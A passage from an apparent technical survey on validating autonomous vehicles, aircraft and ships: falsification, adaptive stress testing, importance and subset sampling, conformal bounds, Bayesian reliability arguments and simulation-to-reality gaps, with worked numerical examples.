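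Bulat and colleagues propose a measure that rewards the right decision:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where passing is possible + share of stops where it is not).

Over three series of tests, including left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 scored 0.60, the best result of any learned system. A car that always stops scores 0.5. In the left turns, TFv6 waited in only 6 of the 29 cases where the gap in traffic was too short. A rule-based program that receives the true positions of other vehicles waited in 13 of them.

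### Measuring how close a run came to failure

Small steps in one quantity are affordable, but a real system faces many kinds of perturbation at once. A search program can explore combinations if it has a number that shows how close each run came to failing. Engineers can calculate one with signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its operators include "always" and "eventually". Each requirement gives every run a robustness value, ρ, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. For "always keep at least 2 m from the obstacle", the value is the smallest gap minus 2:

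ρ = min over time of (gap − 2).

For "eventually", ρ is the largest value over time instead of the smallest. If two requirements must both hold, ρ is the lower of their two values. When one value is in metres and the other in metres per second, ρ depends on how the tester scales them.

Suppose the car from the braking example travels at 15 m/s and triggers braking when its sensor reads a gap of 30 m. The table shows the true gap each second, first under nominal conditions and then with a sensor that overestimates distance by 5% and brakes that decelerate the car at only 5.5 m/s².

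| Time after the order to stop | Gap, nominal | Gap, perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30.00 m | 28.57 m |
| 1 s | 15.75 m | 14.26 m |
| 2 s | 6.75 m | 4.76 m |
| 3 s | 3.75 m | 0.76 m |
| 4 s | 3.75 m | 0.62 m |
| ρ | 3.75 − 2 = 1.75 | 0.62 − 2 = −1.38 |

The perturbed run is a counterexample. The car does not hit the obstacle, but it violates the 2 m requirement.

An optimizer finds such a run by lowering ρ step by step. If the sensor reads too far by a fraction e and the brakes achieve b, then in this example

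ρ = 30/(1 + e) − 7.5 − 112.5/b − 2.

Suppose the tester allows sensor errors of up to 5% and braking rates from 5.5 to 6 m/s². The search starts at nominal conditions, where ρ is 1.75. Raising the sensor error to 5% lowers ρ to 0.32, which is still safe, so the optimizer keeps that error and reduces the braking rate. At 5.5 m/s², ρ falls to −1.38, a violation. The same braking rate with an accurate sensor would have given 0.05, so a tester who varied one condition at a time would have found no violation.

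A real system has no such formula, so the optimizer runs a simulation, calculates ρ from the recorded gaps, and tries new conditions close to those with the lowest values. This kind of search is called falsification. But ρ depends only on the worst moment, so it does not reflect changes that bring other moments closer to failure. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation* describes a smoothed version that takes other moments into account.

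### Searching for the most likely failure

Falsification searches for the lowest robustness, which usually occurs under the most extreme perturbations the tester allows. Almost any system fails if the perturbations are extreme enough. If an oncoming car swerves into the lane at the last moment, no driver can avoid it, so a simulation that ends this way reveals little about the system. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats finding the most likely failure as a separate task from falsification.

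In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the tester supplies a probability model of the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or other people's manoeuvres. The method then looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances x₀, x₁, … that ends in failure, where a sequence's probability is the product p(x₀) × p(x₁) × …. A failure that needs ten disturbances in a row, each with probability one half, is about as likely as one that needs a single 1-in-1,000 event.

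The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect the highest total reward. At each time step, the program chooses a disturbance and receives

- log p(x) while the simulation continues
- a large fixed reward if it ends in failure
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the miss distance.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program gets a higher reward for finding a likelier path. The miss distance guides the program towards a failure before it has found one, much as ρ does in falsification.

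#### Aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS Xa, a version of ACAS X for large aircraft that orders climbs and descents. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied the prototypes in compiled form, so the researchers could not see or set the software's internal state. They controlled the simulator's random number seeds instead. The same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising point and continue from there.

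Each search started from a fixed position and varied how the pilots flew when no advisory was in force. During an advisory, it varied their turns and speeds. A model based on US radar data gave the probability of each manoeuvre. The simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three. Failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

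The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an advisory, so following the advisory brought them closer together. In some three-aircraft cases, the system advised all three to climb at the same rate. The aircraft exchange coordination messages in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

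These shares are not accident rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to a close encounter and then searched for the worst outcome. The search can also compare two systems by looking for encounters in which only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system, TCAS, failed.

Flight tests could not have replaced this work. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that flight tests during development cover only a small number of encounters, in which the aircraft can always stay safely apart.

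The ranking by likelihood is only as accurate as the probability model. In some of the failures, a pilot in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. Lee and colleagues consider this even rarer than their model implies, because the simulation left out the traffic alert that real pilots would already have received. The likelihood also doesn't account for how probable the starting position is, and one of the failures began from a position that aircraft may never reach in practice.

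#### A later use on cars

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren et al., 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A year later, Corso and colleagues reported that such searches tend to return collisions the car could not have avoided, and to find the same kind repeatedly. They changed the reward to favour collisions that involved improper behaviour by the car and differed from those already found. A likely failure is therefore not necessarily informative, since a collision with a pedestrian who steps out too late may be both fairly likely and unavoidable.

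### Testing a ship's collision avoidance

Most searches stop when they find a failure or run out of time. *Automatic Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Ships Using Gaussian Processes and Temporal Logic* (Torben, Glomsrud and colleagues, 2022) describes one that can also stop when it has tested enough. Torben and colleagues applied it to the collision-avoidance system of a small, fast vessel. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, so every simulated encounter has a robustness value. The requirements include keeping a safe distance from other vessels and following the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea.

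A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses the results so far to estimate the robustness of untested encounters and the uncertainty of each estimate. Suppose it predicts that a vessel approaching from a certain angle will stay 40 m outside the safe distance, with a standard deviation of 30 m. Two standard deviations below the estimate is −20 m, so a violation is still plausible and the encounter is worth simulating. If the simulation shows a margin of 45 m, the uncertainty falls for that angle and similar ones. The search ends when it finds a violation or when the estimates are safely above zero throughout the chosen range. Torben and colleagues report that the method completed verifications and found failures that would be hard to find by hand.

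The conclusion that the vessel is safe depends on the assumption that similar encounters have similar results. This is doubtful wherever the system chooses between maneuvers. A ship may pass behind another vessel at one angle and cut in front of it at a slightly different angle. If the simulated encounters all fall on one side of the angle where the maneuver changes, the model will make wrong predictions with high confidence about encounters on the other side.

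Adaptive stress testing does not need that assumption, but it provides no comparable basis for deciding when to stop testing. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it as an option for ship software whose inner workings the tester cannot examine.

### When a search finds no failure

Lee and colleagues found no failure in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. They could not tell whether no failure was possible or the search had missed one. To conclude anything from such a result, a tester needs a coverage argument, which is a reason to believe that the tests represent the untested cases.

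The braking formula shows that, for braking rates between 5.5 and 6 m/s², ρ falls by at most 3.72 m for each 1 m/s² of lost braking. A single test at 6 m/s² with an accurate sensor gives a ρ of 1.75 m, so the car meets the requirement for every rate down to 6 − 1.75/3.72, or about 5.53 m/s². One simulation can cover this whole range because there is a known limit on how fast ρ changes with the braking rate. A system with a large neural network usually has no useful limit of this kind.

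Without one, the tester can try to spread the tests evenly. Adaptive random testing, for example, places each new test far from earlier ones that passed, on the assumption that failures occur in connected regions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends evenly spread tests as a fallback when testing the hardest tasks reveals no failure. As with the grids of states in a proof, the number of tests needed rises steeply with the number of conditions, and a failure can still lie between two tests.

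Developers sometimes measure coverage inside the network instead, by counting how many of its artificial neurons the tests activate, but even activating every neuron does not show that the car stopped in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) considers both neuron coverage and varied inputs limited evidence of system-level safety.

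All these methods explore only the conditions someone chose to vary, and seemingly similar choices can give different results. SimLingo needed a gap of about 3.4 m between two parked cars, more than any other system Bulat and colleagues tested. Between a vending machine and street barriers, it got through a gap of 2.44 m, narrower than any other system managed. In another series, with a vending machine and two bins at the roadside, TFv6 refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing projected into its lane. Tests that varied only the gap between parked cars would have missed both SimLingo's 2.44 m result and TFv6's refusals.

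### Different verdicts from the same test

Simulators do not always give the same result twice. Bulat and colleagues ran one CARLA test five times with the same random seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until the car hit something and then diverged, so in this case the score varied even though the collision was repeatable. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) had already measured significant variation between CARLA runs with the same starting conditions and sequence of events.

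Repeated runs of the same simulated test can differ. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), the causes include parallel computations that finish in a different order and small changes in how long a neural network takes to run. A command that arrives slightly later can then change the rest of the run. Some simulators avoid this problem. Bulat and colleagues used Isaac Sim to test a warehouse robot and confirmed that repeated runs were identical to the last bit.

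Test verdicts can also differ between simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) shows a lane-keeping system that failed on a road in Donkey and BeamNG but passed on the same road in Udacity. Agreement among several simulators makes a verdict more credible, although they may all differ from a real road in the same way.

Inconsistent results are a particular problem for a search because the optimizer compares each run with the last, so random variation can look like progress. The optimizer may also discard a dangerous scenario that passes by chance. A scenario that ends in a crash 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing a single test and a 17% chance of passing five in a row. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat each run as one sample, test every setting several times and give an interval for the point at which behaviour changes.

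## Estimates of how often a system leaves its envelope

A search for failures can show that a system can leave its envelope, but not how often it will. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position contained random errors. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 random runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second search method, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, produced them in about 3%.

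None of these figures is the truck's collision rate. The two searches favoured errors that lead to collisions, and 2,000 random runs are too few to reveal a rare event.

### Counting failures in random runs

To estimate a failure rate, a tester draws the conditions of each run at random, with the frequencies they have in real use. If m of n runs leave the envelope, the estimated failure probability is m/n. For independent runs with a true failure probability p, the estimate has a standard error, or typical error, of

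√(p(1 − p)/n).

For rare failures, the typical error is about 1/√m of the estimate, where m is the number of failures observed. It is 10% with 100 failures and 50% with four, regardless of the number of runs.

A test without failures gives an estimate of zero, which is probably too low, but it still supports an upper bound. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

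n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the test would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Engineers therefore state with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For the truck, the bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, so it might still collide in one out of 700 such cut-ins.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues stress in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) that this kind of confidence describes how severe the test was. It is not a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on how plausible a low rate was before the test.

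Bak and Tran found 0.07 unsafe runs per 1.5 million for ACAS Xu with changing altitude, or about one in 21 million. At that rate, a tester would need about 64 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one. A batch of 1.5 million runs without a failure would support an upper bound of only one in 500,000 on the failure rate, about 43 times the estimate. The estimate rests on about seven unsafe runs, so the number of runs needed could plausibly be anywhere from 31 million to 160 million.

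The bound also requires independent runs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 test scenarios, of which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that were irrelevant to the car's driving. The 95% upper bound on a car's failure rate is 5.6% if it passes 52 independent, randomly chosen scenarios, but 53% if it passes only four.

Simulated drives can make an estimate from expensive real drives more precise. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs each real drive with a simulated copy. If the copies pass closer to other vehicles than simulated drives usually do, the real drives in the sample probably pass closer than usual too, and the method corrects for this. At intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 additional simulated ones gave an estimate of the average closest distance as precise as one from 807 real drives alone. This worked because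 the real and simulated distances were strongly correlated. The method helps less with crashes, because 138 drives may not include any.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of conditions x in real use and q(x) is their probability in the test, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

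failure probability ≈ (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed runs.

Suppose a road is icy on one drive in 1,000, and the car collides on 20% of icy drives and on no others. The true collision probability is 0.0002 per drive, so a tester has an 82% chance of seeing no collision in 1,000 ordinary runs.

Now the tester makes half of the 1,000 runs icy, and about 100 of those 500 or so icy runs end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. The typical error is just under 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 550,000 runs for the same precision.

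The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester emphasises the wrong danger. Suppose the car also collides on one in 2,500 drives without ice, because of low sun. The true probability is then 0.0006. The test contains only about 500 runs without ice, so there is again an 82% chance that none of them includes a low-sun collision. In that case the tester would report 0.0002 with a small standard error. One such collision would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 0.0022. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly all of them are far from the true probability.

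Some statistical bounds remain valid even with such hidden failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator whose guarantee holds for a finite number of samples, and mentions Hoeffding's inequality as one general tool. This inequality needs only the number of runs and the largest possible weight. In the example, it would show only that the collision probability is below about 8%.

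#### Driving tests with altered traffic

In traffic, a test can alter the behaviour of other vehicles at every moment, and the weight of a run is the product of the weights for each moment. If a tester doubles the probability of an aggressive manoeuvre at each of 20 moments, a run in which all 20 manoeuvres occur has a weight of about one in a million. A few runs with large weights can then dominate the estimate and give it a high variance. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* gives this variance as a reason why many methods handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

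Shuo Feng and colleagues tested a real automated car on motorway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles. They trained the networks that control those vehicles only on data from safety-critical moments, which made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a later test. For each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle, it calculates

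criticality = probability of the manoeuvre × probability that it causes a crash.

The test makes critical manoeuvres more frequent for one vehicle and lets the others behave naturally, which limits the variation in weights. It predicts crashes using a model of human driving in place of the car under test. The test may therefore seldom expose a weakness that human drivers do not share, such as the weakness in low sun in the example.

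*TeraSim* (2025) reports about 6,000 simulated runs of the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The estimated crash rate was one per 240 miles, about 2,000 times that of an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the true positions of surrounding objects, so this rate does not include crashes caused by perception errors.

An AI model's own random choices can also cause rare failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues slightly alter a model's weights to make a rare action more likely, then correct their estimate for the change. They evaluated the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion.

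### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare failure in stages. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 simulations of a car approaching an obstacle and finds that the worst 100 came within 4 m of it. The tester makes small random changes to those 100 runs, keeping only changed runs that still come within 4 m, until there are 1,000 such runs. The worst 100 of these come within 1.5 m. The tester repeats the process, and 50 of the 1,000 runs that come within 1.5 m end in a collision. The estimated collision probability is

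0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

*SCARCE* (2026) explains that staged sampling saves runs because the number needed grows with the logarithm of 1/P, where P is the failure probability. In ordinary sampling, it grows with 1/P itself. Estimating a failure probability of one in a million takes six stages, or about 6,000 runs. The typical error is at least 23%, and ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that.

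The method depends on near misses leading the search to failures. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the samples can become trapped in one region when a system can fail in several ways. In the example, the worst 100 runs might all involve wet roads. A sensor fault that causes a collision without milder near misses would then drop out of the test at the first stage. Kanjilal and Bect propose keeping samples in several directions at every stage. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, already use similar methods but find them difficult when a scenario has many variables.

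### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a bound for the next run without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Suppose a car predicts the path of each pedestrian it meets. An engineer records 99 encounters and scores each by the greatest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment. The 95th smallest score is 0.8 m. The probability is then at least 95% that the prediction will stay within 0.8 m of the pedestrian throughout the next encounter.

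The reasoning requires the encounters to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. In general, with n recorded runs and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The same method can bound a safety margin. If an engineer records 199 emergency stops and the tenth smallest remaining gap is 1.2 m, the next stop has at least a 95% probability of leaving a gap of at least 1.2 m.

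The 95% is an average over all the sets of runs the engineer might have recorded. With 99 runs, about one set in 20 gives a bound that holds less than 91% of the time. For a failure rate of one in a million, the engineer needs at least 999,999 runs, because with fewer runs, the required rank is higher than the number of scores.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose the engineer recorded only on dry days, and in rain the error exceeds 0.8 m in 30% of encounters. If a fifth of later encounters happen in rain, the bound holds 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in rain. Successive images from one drive are also not exchangeable with images from other drives. Using the bound can itself change conditions, because pedestrians may move differently from those in the recordings if the car relies on the bound to pass closer to them.

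Engineers can calibrate separately for each condition, or reweight the recordings if they know how the frequencies have changed. They can also allow for a limited shift. If the probability of any event changes by at most ε, the bound still holds with a probability of about 1 − α − ε. Other versions adjust the bound during use but control only the long-run average, so a system may fail many times before the bound has adjusted enough.

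### Obstacle detection for driverless freight trains

Engineers can also calculate a failure rate from the error rates of components. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) does this for driverless freight trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. The hazard is that the system reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. The paper takes 10⁻⁷ per hour, or once in 10 million hours, as the tolerable rate.

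The system has three modules, each with two cameras and two detection programs. One program is a neural network, and the other can use conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either program does, and the train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track. The train therefore misses an obstacle only if all six programs miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assumed that each program misses 4% of obstacles, since published results suggested that rates below 2% were not yet achievable. They also assumed that an obstacle or degraded sensor data occurs twice a day. If the misses are independent, the hazard rate is

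(2/24) × (0.04²)³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

which is about 300 times better than required. One module alone would have a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ by the same calculation (the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵), which is far too high.

The result depends almost entirely on the programs' misses being independent. Suppose 1% of each program's misses involve obstacles that all six miss, such as a grey object on grey ballast in poor light.

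| | All misses independent | 1% of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| One program misses the obstacle | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Both programs in a module miss it | 0.0016 | 0.0020 |
| All three modules miss it | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0004 |
| Hazard rate per hour | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The shared misses barely affect one module, but they raise the system's hazard rate about 100,000-fold, to more than 300 times the limit.

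Gleirscher and colleagues recognise the problem and propose a statistical test for independence. The test identifies the pixels that determined each program's answer and checks whether the two sets are related. Passing it is weak evidence of independence, because two programs could rely on different pixels and still both miss a grey object. To show directly that shared misses are rare enough, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent obstacle encounters without a shared miss, by the zero-failure bound. One train encountering two obstacles a day would take about 3,400 years to reach that number. Testing on a large image collection would be faster, but the images would have to represent the obstacles that trains actually meet.

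Fog and snow can affect all the cameras at once. The researchers expect at least one program in each module to detect this and stop the train. They also note that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults, so certification would need another standard, ANSI/UL 4600.

### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate the reliability required in aviation. A typical requirement is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10¹⁰ hours (about 1.1 million years). Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Demonstrating this rate with 95% confidence would take three times as long without any failure.

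They considered three ways around this. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed faults. Even if that trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another is to test faster, which would help with a system that makes one decision a day. But flight-control software makes ten or more a second, and each test takes at least as long as the real calculation.

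Estimates of how often a redundant system fails can be far too low if they assume that its components fail independently. Suppose a system runs three versions of a program and fails when two of them fail together. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, but an engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

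Butler and Finelli considered tests that treat the software as a black box. Importance sampling can estimate much smaller probabilities than these tests can, but only if the tester knows how often each condition occurs and the simulator responds correctly. In the icy-road example, if ice is twice as common as the tester thinks, the true collision rate is twice the estimate. Evidence about very rare conditions has the same limits as evidence about very rare failures.

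### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian inference

One reply to Butler and Finelli is that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference expresses this knowledge as a probability distribution, called a prior, and updates it with the test results. When failures are rare, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than anyone intended.

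Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for only a partial prior. The assessor might have a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result. To support a claim that the rate is below p, the least favourable prior after a test without failures puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. For 95% confidence in the claim, the necessary amount of testing is then

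n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied this to a claim that an automated car has no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, where the design goal is a rate 100 times lower. The zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Zhao and colleagues give the conservative figures for 10% and 90%, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence that the car meets its design goal | Miles without a fatality for 95% confidence |
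|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The last row shows how much the required road testing depends on the prior. An assessor who begins with 95% confidence needs no road tests, so the prior itself needs strong evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, and from the record of similar systems.

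This reply works better for moderate targets than for aviation. Starting with 90% confidence that flight software is far better than required cuts the testing time by a factor of four, but the test would still take about 85 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

A single failure can also undo the advantage. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can miss a danger or raise a false alarm. If the records show a failure but not its type, further successful operation can restore the assessor's confidence, but if they show a missed danger, and the prior allows that a good monitor never misses one, no amount of successful operation can restore 95% confidence. Ignoring the type of failure can therefore make the assessment too optimistic.

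Salako and Muhammad also examined the case where the assessor is not certain that successive results are independent. As the monitor continues to operate without failure, confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero. A very long run of successes can mean that the monitor has met only easy conditions.

Software updates create a similar difficulty. Suppose the manufacturer installs a new version after a car has driven the 69 million miles. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million more miles without a fatality. An assessor who is 80% confident needs about 170 million, more than twice the original test.

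## Studies of whether models and simulators match the real system

A collision rate estimated in simulation applies to a real car only if the simulated car, sensors and traffic behave enough like the real ones. Proofs likewise depend on their equations and on the sensor errors they allow for. Researchers can check these modelling assumptions by running the same test in a simulator and on a track, comparing a model with newly collected data, or having the machine monitor its own conditions while it operates.

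### Which assumptions researchers state

An assumption must be written down before others can test it. Li and colleagues, who formulated the rule for transferring a proof about a model to a real machine, surveyed 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and extracted 423 written assumptions and 321 guarantees.

They used grounded theory, which derives categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. In the first step, open coding, they marked every passage that states a guarantee or a condition for one, using cues such as "assume" and "provided that". In the second, axial coding, they revised the tags on a first batch of papers, then gave each assumption one or more of the 14 tags, such as timing or human behaviour. In the third, selective coding, they grouped the tags into four categories. The 423 assumptions produced 637 tagged instances because some had more than one tag.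 For example, a time limit on a camera's detection software counts under both timing and perception.

| Category | Share of tagged instances | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | Form of the equations, accuracy of the model, properties of neural networks |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Surroundings, other agents, faults, reliance on simulators or maps |
| Physical | 18.7% | Starting states, actuator limits, timing |
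| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Sensor noise, delay, missed detections |

The form of the model accounts for 35.5% of the instances and its accuracy for 14.3%. Assumptions specific to neural networks, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input, account for only about 4%. Perception assumptions also made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance guarantees. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses rely on an unstated assumption of accurate sensing, which the faulty range sensor violated in the braking example.

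The survey is better evidence about how researchers write than about how real systems fail. The coders coded the material by hand and double-coded only 10% to 20% of it, and they may have put some statements about sensors or networks under their broad tag for the form of the model. Because they selected papers with explicit guarantees, the survey probably under-represents work on perception and on deployed systems. A count also does not measure importance, since one false assumption about a sensor can invalidate a guarantee.

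Li and colleagues ask researchers to state limits on noise, delay and missed detections, and to show how the guarantee changes with those limits. For the braking car at 15 m/s, researchers could report that each percentage point of range error adds about 0.26 m to the range reading at which the car must command the stop.

### The same tests in simulation and on a track

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something obtained in simulation and its real counterpart. *Mind the Gap!* measured it in 2021 with a 1:16-scale electric car and a simulated copy, on a track 11 m long and 52 cm wide. The researchers trained three kinds of lane-keeping network, with one version of each for the simulator and another for the physical car. All six drove 50 laps without leaving the track.

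The researchers then digitally altered the camera images while the cars drove. They used 19 alterations, such as blur, artificial fog and changed brightness, at five strengths, which gave 285 pairs of tests. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the pairs, worse for the physical car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%.

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compared simulation with tests of a full-size self-driving car on a closed track. A program generated scenarios from a formal description and simulated them, and the researchers repeated selected ones on the track.

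| | Small car, altered images | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures that also failed physically | About 91% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Simulated passes that also passed physically | 61 of 86 (71%) | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| All physical runs that failed | 206 of 285 (72%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |

The 91% follows from the other counts for the small car, which differ by one or two between the paper's own tables.

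Simulated failures carried over to physical tests more often for the small car, and simulated passes more often for the full-size car, but much of this contrast comes from the difficulty of the tests. When most physical runs fail anyway, a predicted failure will usually come true. A more informative measure is how much the simulated result changes the likelihood of physical failure. For the small car, physical failure was about three times as common after a simulated failure as after a simulated pass. For the full-size car, it was about nine times as common, but that figure is very uncertain because, even if the eight runs were independent, five failures would be compatible with a true rate from 24% to 91%.

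Agreement also varied with the kind of perturbation. When the researchers changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, the small car passed 18 of 45 tests in simulation but 7 physically. When they reduced the image resolution, it passed 30 in simulation and 35 physically. An adversarial pattern calculated to push the steering to one side caused 32 failures in 36 simulated tests and 22 in the physical ones, and no physical result was worse than its simulated counterpart. The researchers suggest that noise in real images weakens the pattern.

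In ordinary driving, the steering angles in the two environments were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions on the track differed, and the physical car's path was less smooth. Comparing only the networks' outputs would therefore have overstated the simulator's fidelity.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in training data between the two versions of each network, or from chance, since each test ran only once in each environment. The fog was also artificial in both environments, so the experiment does not show whether simulated fog resembles real fog.

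To choose which tests passed in simulation to repeat physically, the researchers estimated the network's uncertainty. They ran it several times on each image, switching off random parts each time, and measured how much its answers varied. Repeating only the 42 passes with above-median uncertainty would have exposed 21 of the 25 hidden failures, leaving four among the other 44 passes.

### Finding the source of a mismatch

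A simulated car can differ from a real one in its sensor data or in how it moves. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) separated these differences by replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages.

| Set-up | Sensor data | Motion |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real |
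| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated objects added | Real |
| Real-world test | Real | Real |

The experiments used a small car with a camera and a depth sensor. The car had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles on two indoor tracks. For mixed reality, a motion-capture system measured the car's position 100 times a second. The simulator drew a virtual obstacle as it would appear from that position, and software pasted it into the camera image. For the depth sensor, the software kept the nearer of the real and simulated distances at each pixel, so a virtual box could hide the wall behind it.

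If the same car fails with simulated images but not with real ones, the images are the likely cause. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that differences in perception changed the car's behaviour more than differences in motion did. Mixed reality reproduced real failures better than either set-up with fully simulated images.

This suggests that a developer with a similar system should improve the simulated images before refining the tyre model. The order might be different for a full-size car on a wet motorway, because a small car at indoor speeds puts little strain on its tyres and suspension. Mixed reality also lets a car hit a virtual obstacle without damaging itself or injuring anyone.

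### Checking a perception model in a new environment

Perception surrogates and error models describe the conditions in which engineers collected their data. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure how far a proof based on such data still applies under different conditions.

They use an interval Markov decision process, which gives each move from one state to another a range of probabilities, because limited data cannot fix the exact value. In an ordinary Markov chain, such as the one Watson and colleagues built for the taxiing aircraft, each move has a single probability. If a network misjudges the distance in 20 of 200 images from one position, for example, the 95% interval for its error rate there is about 6% to 15%. The process also allows several choices in a state, because each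 state is a small tile containing many exact positions, which can lead to different tiles. Formally, it consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of choices, and a probability interval [a, b] for each combination of state, choice and next state.

The method has three steps:

1. The engineers collect position estimates in every tile of the original environment and calculate the intervals.
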